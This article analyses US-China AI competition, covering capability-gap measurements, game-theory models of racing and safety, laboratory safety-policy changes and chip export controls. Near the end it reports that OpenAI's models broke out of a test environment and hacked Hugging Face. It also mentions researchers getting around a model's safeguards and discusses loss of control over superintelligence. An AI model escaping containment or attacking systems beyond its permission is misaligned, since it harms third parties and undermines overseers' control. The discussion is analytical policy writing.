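# Strategic competition over AI between the United States and China

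## The two countries, what AI is made from, and who is ahead

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and both governments treat a lead in it as a source of national power. The competition took its present form in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It intensified in January 2025, when DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. By late 2026 the competition involved trade law, criminal courts, intelligence agencies and summit diplomacy.

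The two countries compete over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that computers adjust during training until the model produces useful text, code and images. Whoever has the weights can run and modify the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone may download.

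### The actors

The American companies OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini, from its DeepMind laboratory) lead the field, followed by Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The three leaders keep the weights of their best models private. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. Most of them publish weights, though Alibaba keeps its largest models closed. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted 50 American models against 30 Chinese ones and put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion (summarised in Caixin Global, 2026). China led in research publications.

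The laboratories depend on chip companies. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the processors that train frontier models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Huawei, the telecommunications company, designs the main Chinese alternative and has to rely on Chinese factories because American rules cut it off from TSMC.

On the American side, the Commerce Department matters most. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, the rules that require a government licence to send specified goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models, including Chinese ones. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has officially called AI "super intelligence", and NIST now publishes the centre's notices under the acronym CAISSI. In Beijing,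 the Cyberspace Administration of China vets AI services before the public may use them, the Ministry of Commerce administers China's own export controls, and the National Development and Reform Commission steers industrial investment. All three answer to the Communist Party leadership.

### What a frontier model is made from

Building a frontier model requires chips, electricity, data, researchers and methods. A country short of one of these can sometimes buy, rent, copy or steal it, and the available options vary considerably by input.

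Chips supply compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. A company can buy chips, smuggle them if the law forbids the sale, or rent them over a network from a data centre in a third country (known as remote access). Copying them is much harder, because a stolen design is of little use without a factory that can print features a few nanometres across, and the machines for such factories are also under export control. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

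The electricity that runs AI chips has to be generated in the country where the chips are, since it cannot be smuggled in. China has the advantage here because it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad also gets the foreign electricity that powers them.

Some training data is free, since anyone can copy text from the public web. Developers also pay experts to write problems and worked solutions, and they build practice environments in which models learn to carry out long tasks. A rival can gain some of the benefit of that spending through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Anthropic has accused five Chinese laboratories of doing this illicitly. People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains.

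Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers or countries. Methods spread even more easily because laboratories publish many of them, and they matter most to developers that are short of chips. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it claimed about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the earlier Kimi K2 (roughly, how much performance a given amount of compute yields) and credited two changes to the model's architecture, Tom's Hardware reported. Bank of America analysts concluded from K3 that a Chinese laboratory could still make large gains despite its limited compute.

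The finished product is the model's weights. Those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after compression, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site IT Home. They fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Someone who stole the weights of a private American model would have nearly everything that went into it, without paying for the chips, the data or the years of research. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and a great many to serve millions of people.

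### Three things a state may want

Governments in this contest pursue three aims, which commentators often run together under the word "race".

Acquiring capability means having strong AI at one's disposal, by whichever of the routes above.

Influence means shaping what other people use and believe. If foreign companies and ministries build on a country's models, that country gains customers and a say in technical standards. Its developers also decide how the models answer political questions. For this reason, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in 2025 by the US agency NIST, lists censorship among the dangers of DeepSeek's models.

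A state's remaining aim is to have the laboratories on its territory, and the models they make, serve its intentions. This extends the usual meaning of alignment in AI research, which is making an AI system act as its developer or user intends. In 2026 the American government temporarily put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. It also told OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, Fortune (2026) reported.

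These aims conflict, which is a large part of why policy is hard to make. A country that lets its companies publish model weights gains users abroad but also gives its rival a free copy of the model. A government that restricts a dangerous model at home also restricts its own exporters. Anyone who claims that "China is winning" therefore needs to specify which aim they are talking about. Most available measurements concern capability.

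### Measuring the capability gap

The capability gap is how far one country's best models trail the other's, measured in benchmark points or months. As of early December 2026, the best American models are ahead by between three and eight months. The lower estimates come from public releases and general tests, while tests in particular fields and US government evaluations tend to give higher ones.

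A benchmark is a set of test problems with a scoring rule. Once every leading model scores near 100% on a benchmark, its results no longer show which model is better. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models are scored on the index, funded the underlying paper, though Epoch AI owns and runs the index.

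The statistics come from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable model should score higher. The benchmark's slope sets how fast scores rise with capability. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A steep benchmark is good for distinguishing models close to its difficulty, but of little use for models far above or below it.

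Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of results, so a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch sets the scale's arbitrary zero and unit by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

Epoch AI notes that when the index was new, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can handle, measured by how long the task takes a human. The forum post *General capability* objects that the intervals on such a scale depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ, so ten points near the bottom may not represent the same gain in capability as ten near the top. This objection is fair,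 and it is one reason to measure leads in months rather than points.

There are two ways to get months. The quick one uses the trend. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model 7 points behind is 7/14 of a year, or six months, behind. The other way is to look up the day on which an American model first scored as high as the Chinese one and count from there. It needs no assumption that points are equal in size. Here are both methods for four Chinese models, worked out from Epoch's scores up to August 2026:

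| Chinese model | Release (2026) | ECI | Best American score that day | Months behind, at 14 points a year | Months since an American model first scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 158.6 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | 161.7 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 162.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

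The two April models show how unstable these numbers are. They came out four days apart with scores less than two points apart, well within the margin of error, but one is five months behind and the other eight and a half. This is partly because the top American score hardly moved between August and November 2025, so a two-point difference can change the lag by about three months. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 Pro between the two, which raised the top American score by three points. Kimi K3's own margin of error, 154.7 to 159.7, puts its lag anywhere from about three months to about seven.

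Still, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro with its own selection of benchmarks and also put it eight months behind, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months*. CAISI is part of the US government, so it helps that a private institute's data give the same estimate.

The gap has been similar over a longer period. Epoch AI calculated that every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The lag for the Kimi and Qwen releases of summer 2026 is at the low end of that range.

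### The newest models

American models raised the best score on the ECI by about eleven and a half points from June to November 2026, roughly twice the usual pace. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched it. Bogaart and colleagues warn against reading much into a single score. If the pace held, the rule of thumb would change, and seven points would equal three months of progress instead of six.

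China's two newest flagships, Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) and Qwen4-Max (November), came out after the scores in the table. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the best evidence on K3.1 Pro. It applies the look-back method to a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. A model's lag grows by a day every day until something better replaces it, so the lag was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, and counted from then, the lag at launch was 52 days.

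Raschka also measured American open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier. China therefore leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

Qwen4-Max is harder to assess. Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba claimed the model's performance rivals that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alibaba has not released the weights, so comparisons of open-weight models exclude it, and the claim rests on the company's word. Its predecessor, Qwen 3.8 Max, was about five months behind.

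A model's standing on the Intelligence Index, a second scale from Artificial Analysis, can change within weeks. On the day K3.1 Pro appeared, it scored 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Scores also cannot be compared across versions of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) lists the older and weaker K3 at 57, above K3.1 Pro's 55, because the company has changed the set of tests since July.

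### Why the measures disagree

Kimi K3 drew opposite verdicts within weeks of its release in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model contradicted American estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then jointly tested K3 on offensive hacking tasks and found it far behind the leading American models, though ahead of every other open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

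Part of the disagreement is about which American models count. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) pointed out that the rankings that placed K3 third in the world left out Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had not released to the public. Raschka gives the same warning about the 93-day figure, since laboratories may have reached a given score in private well before they sold a model that could. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, but American developers have far more compute to train models that they keep for themselves, so public figures more likely understate the American lead than overstate it. This matters most to people who worry about how laboratories use AI internally, such as to build the next model.

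Developers also tune models to the tests by training on problems that resemble a well-known benchmark, which can raise scores without improving performance on other work. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose problems no developer has seen. Narrower tests also show a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking and about seven in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, compared with an average of four on the general index.

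Moonshot's K3.1 Pro ranked lower in real use than in the company's own benchmarks, which put it about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Agent Arena leaderboard ranks models by what happens in people's actual working sessions, including whether they praise the result, correct the model or run into errors. 问舟 reported that K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models there and 13th overall, based on a sample of more than 17,500 sessions.

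Tuning cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Kimi K3 also did well on problems that Moonshot could not have trained on. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that Artificial Analysis keeps entirely private, K3 came second in the world with a rating of 1543, against 1574 for Claude Fable 5. If the rating works as it does in chess, Fable's work would win only about 54 out of 100 comparisons with K3's. But Artificial Analysis also found that K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

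The ranking changes again when models are compared on cost. Models are priced per million tokens, the word fragments they read and write, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task if it writes at length. K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, but it wrote 150 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 87 million, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts its cost at $2.11 per task. DeepSeek has aimed for the low-cost end of the market. In July, on an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models did worse than American ones on cost, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven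 benchmarks.

A government that fears a rival's cyberweapons will look at the rival's most capable AI, however expensive it is. For influence abroad, a model that is eight months old, costs a few cents per task and runs on the customer's own machines may count for more than the most capable one. Even the most capable models fall short of what many buyers want. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

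## Why rivals race and what racing does to safety

A lead of three to eight months is small enough that either country can hope to finish ahead, which tempts both to hurry. Scholars of arms races analyse such situations with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two standard games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, resemble the competition over AI but lead to opposite advice.

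### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or to hold back. If both hold back, life goes on much as now and each scores 6 out of 10. If one builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the winner scores 10 and the loser, now at the winner's mercy, scores 0. If the builder loses control of the AI or the rivalry turns into war, both score 0.

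Call the probability of disaster p. A country that races alone can expect 10(1 − p). If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first and can expect 5(1 − p). With p at 10%, the payoffs look like this, with the American score first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| US races | 9, 0 | 4.5, 4.5 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 9 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4.5 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 4.5 each, when both would have got 6 by holding back. Promises don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its own.

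Now let both governments believe that the chance of disaster is 50%:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to leave and chase a passing hare. The United States now does best to hold back if China does, but it should still race if China races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is at least 71% likely to do the same. If the chance of disaster were 80%, a 20% likelihood that China would hold back would be enough.

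One game turns into the other when p passes 40%, the point at which racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. Two officials who agree about what China is likely to do can therefore still disagree about whether to race, if one puts the danger at 10% and the other at 50%. Mutual restraint also requires both governments to believe that p is above 40%. If Washington thinks the danger is 50% and Beijing thinks it is 10%, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington, knowing this, will race as well.

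### How much safety a racer gives up

Developers can reduce the danger, which the tables treat as fixed, by taking more care, but doing so takes time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability decides the race if μ is large, but a mediocre team can win by taking fewer precautions if μ is small.

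The teams also share a level of enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real position in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost balance, which happens at

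$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Below that ceiling, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the level of safety.

Knowledge also changes the result. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
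| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

When everyone knows everything, the leader takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from overtaking. To win, the runner-up would have to be more reckless than the leader by a margin equal to the difference in capability, Δ. The leader can stop cutting safety once the runner-up would rather lose than take that risk. This happens at a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity and 1 is full enmity. With full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. In this model, a close race between well-informed enemies is very dangerous.

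Today's developers publish benchmark scores with every release, so they are nearer the right-hand column than the left. But secrecy is a doubtful remedy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it also hinders the trust an agreement would need. They add that where enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage, teams with full information about each other can be safer than teams that have information only about themselves. They put more hope in reducing enmity and merging teams.

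The risk in the model depends on whether the teams are countries or laboratories. The United States and China would be two teams, but their main laboratories would be about ten, and some of the sharpest rivalries are between laboratories in California. With μ = 2, full enmity and no information, the risk is zero for two teams and 80% for ten. An agreement between the governments would do little to reduce the risk from competition among laboratories unless it also bound the companies.

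The model's harshest assumption is that safety only slows a team down. A participant in the forum discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers need some safety for their AI to work at all in the real world. That would set a minimum for s, though perhaps a low one.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) responds to such proposals by accepting their premises and drawing the opposite conclusion.

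Katzke and Futerman attribute two premises to those who want to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires a jump in capability too abrupt for rivals to keep up or step in, and large enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first. From these premises, Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers, which a state would have to survive one after another to win.

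The first risk is war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman find problems with three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety. Good security doesn't help much either, because China would have more reason to attack the project if it could not steal the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on their paper, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more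 likely to end in war.

This step would require the attacker to risk nuclear retaliation because of a forecast about a machine that nobody has built. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a government might prefer that risk to permanent defeat, and they cite war games in which the country that was behind regularly attacked.

The next danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is overall, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI could give a country a decisive advantage. It would be worse because nobody could stop an AI that can defeat any army, and more likely because an abrupt jump in capability would leave little time to develop methods of control.

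Finally, whoever controlled the AI within the United States, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans. A race meant to protect democracy from Chinese authoritarianism could therefore end American democracy. This should worry an American president more than it worries the Chinese Communist Party, since China is not a democracy. Party leaders might well fear, however, that a general or company head would gain control of the AI before they did.

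Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, any risk of disaster that is more than negligible is enough to make both prefer mutual restraint. But this conclusion depends on the premise about survival, which doesn't hold for every kind of state. In the table above, a 10% risk, which is hardly negligible, still produced a prisoner's dilemma because victory was worth so much more than restraint. A state that wants only to be secure gains no more from victory than from mutual restraint. If winning scores 6 instead of 10 for that reason, any danger at all makes racing alone the worse choice. A state that wants to dominate, however, can accept the argument about the dangers and still race.

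Each side also needs a way to check on the other. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, so they would not have to be perfect.

Inspections can reveal military secrets along with compliance, so arms control works best for technologies that are easy to tell apart from civilian ones and that the economy does not yet rely on. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. This is the weakest part of their case, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence are working towards it with the same chips, data centres and general-purpose models that earn their revenue. Satellite photographs of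 a data centre don't show what is running inside, and Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues, using a formal model, that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. The 2026 proposals for a joint slowdown depend on the same hope.

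### Would a lead be decisive?

Experts disagree about whether leading in AI would bring a decisive advantage, and the dispute is mostly about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In its full form, models would build their successors without people. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, says this is not yet possible but may be near. It calls the effect on the leader's position the fundamental question in the American debate about technology controls.

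Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls on China believe that the first country to build AI that can improve itself could gain a permanent lead, and that the United States has limited time to use its advantage in chips. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, sees self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. Both companies have money at stake, because Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and Nvidia would like to sell chips to them.

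The disagreement is about how much automating AI research would speed it up. If the leader automates its research and then progresses ten times as fast, and the follower reaches the same point seven months later (the average Chinese lag), the leader will by then have made as much progress as it would have made in 70 months at its old speed, or nearly six years. If its speed only doubles, the same lead is worth 14 months. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic treats AI research as dangerously automated once a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. That is a doubling, well short of the speedup that a decisive lead would probably require.

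If the speed-up came in stages, it would also help the follower before it had caught up, and followers can copy. But experiments need chips, and the United States has far more of them. The two camps want to use that advantage differently. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of controls would give the United States 12 times China's compute in 2027. Under a more permissive deal with Beijing, the ratio would peak at seven that year and fall to between three and five by 2030.

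If the leader gained only a modest edge, so that winning scored 7 and losing 5, a danger of about 14% would be enough to make mutual restraint better than racing alone. A country that held back while its rival raced would also give up less, 0.9 points instead of 4.5 at a 10% danger. Believing that the winner will gain a decisive lead makes racing more attractive and, if Katzke and Futerman are right, more dangerous.

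Anthropic holds both beliefs. According to Rhodium Group, they imply that the United States can accept limits on its own speed only if someone also slows China. Export controls would then replace trust, because a rival without chips cannot race, whatever it intends. Sabotaging a rival's project would serve the same purpose by force.

### Is either government racing?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens by declaring the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and presents itself as a roadmap for winning. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* quotes a statement by President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

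The plan is less clear about what would count as winning. According to the extract in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition from the Washington think tank CNAS, the plan compares the contest to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. This is a race for market share and general technological advantage, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from a race to superintelligence. Still, dominance is more than a state needs to survive, and a Chinese planner who takes the plan's language at face value has little reason to expect American restraint.

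The main evidence about Beijing's intentions is the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Its headline targets are for the use of AI, with the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It lists applications from crop breeding to elder care. The South China Morning Post noted that the directive stops short of pursuing AGI. On this reading, China is racing to spread AI through its economy rather than to build AGI.

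But the State Council's plan also calls for new model architectures, breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a country interested only in adoption would hardly need. The South China Morning Post took the emphasis on foundational capabilities as a sign of wider ambitions. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* places AI Plus within a strategy that dates from 2017, when Beijing set out to become a global leader in AI by 2030.

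China could also have a secret project that its published plan leaves out. Its government has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and may stress adoption because that is the contest it can win, in which case its priorities could change once it had more chips. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that adoption is China's declared priority, that its government also wants frontier capability, and that nothing in the plan amounts to a crash programme for superintelligence.

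In a stag hunt, a country that believes its rival is racing will race too, even if that belief is wrong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh titled his 2026 chapter on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race "The most dangerous fiction". If American officials wrongly believed that China was sprinting to superintelligence, their response could give Beijing a reason to start.

### What the laboratories did

Companies make most of the daily decisions about speed, and two of them tested the theory in 2026.

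Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. In its new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

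Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave three further reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. One such requirement was security that could stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers currently impossible. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

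The policy that replaced the promise is close to a stag-hunt strategy. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. It will also delay if it has a clear lead, for as long as the lead lasts. Otherwise it makes no promise to wait. With several American laboratories in close competition and Chinese ones a few months behind, neither condition will be easy to meet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. This loss of trust is damaging because cooperation in a stag hunt depends on assurance.

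In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged senators not to let ill-considered regulation slow America down against China (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). But on 23 September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again, and that a race was no excuse for rash decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) observed that this undercut the industry's usual claim that it cannot escape the race.

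In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early evidence then suggested that the forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. New monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%, an example of the tradeoff between safety and speed in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

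The slowdown was also short. By 3 September OpenAI was close to releasing Astra, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The company had selfish reasons to be careful, since its models had just attacked another business and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams usually take some precautions, because a disaster hurts the winner too. A two-week delay gives up little ground to Chinese rivals who are months behind, though it gives up more to Anthropic. A pause long enough for OpenAI to lose its place at the frontier would have been much stronger evidence that a laboratory can leave the race.

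## American controls on chip exports

Export controls can slow a rival without its agreement, and since 2022 they have been America's main tool against Chinese AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides each licence application under a published review policy. It refuses nearly every application under a "presumption of denial", but may approve or refuse those under "case-by-case review". A change of review policy can therefore open or close a market worth billions of dollars even if the list of controlled chips stays the same.

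The controls also apply to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan, for example, is subject to American law if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. In practice, the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip.

Before October 2022, Washington mostly tried to keep technology from the Chinese military, but the controls introduced that month applied to the whole country. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why officials changed their approach. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to make the best commercial AI available to the military, so a chip sold to a Chinese internet company might end up in military use.

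### How the threshold works

The regulators needed a way to tell a chip that trains AI models from one that draws video games. They chose a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length of each operation}$$

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so counting operations alone would make a chip look better or worse depending on the format. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is about 15,800 either way. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. The manufacturers' published speeds give these results:

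| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The 2022 version of the rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the H100's computing speed, reduced the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the H800. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800s.

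In October 2023 the Biden administration removed this "interconnect bandwidth" test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* describes, and the H800 became a controlled chip. The revision also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting round the limit with many small, efficient chips. A lower tier of controls covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

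Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the export limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 is about 1% below the first of those limits. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 2.9, also below the other limit. Its rated computing power is less than a sixth of an H100's.

That comparison makes the rule look more effective than it was, because TPP is a good guide to how fast a chip trains a model but a poor guide to how fast it runs a finished one. To produce each word, the chip has to read a large part of the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 reads memory about 20% faster than the H100, so it was rather good for serving users even though it was weak for training.

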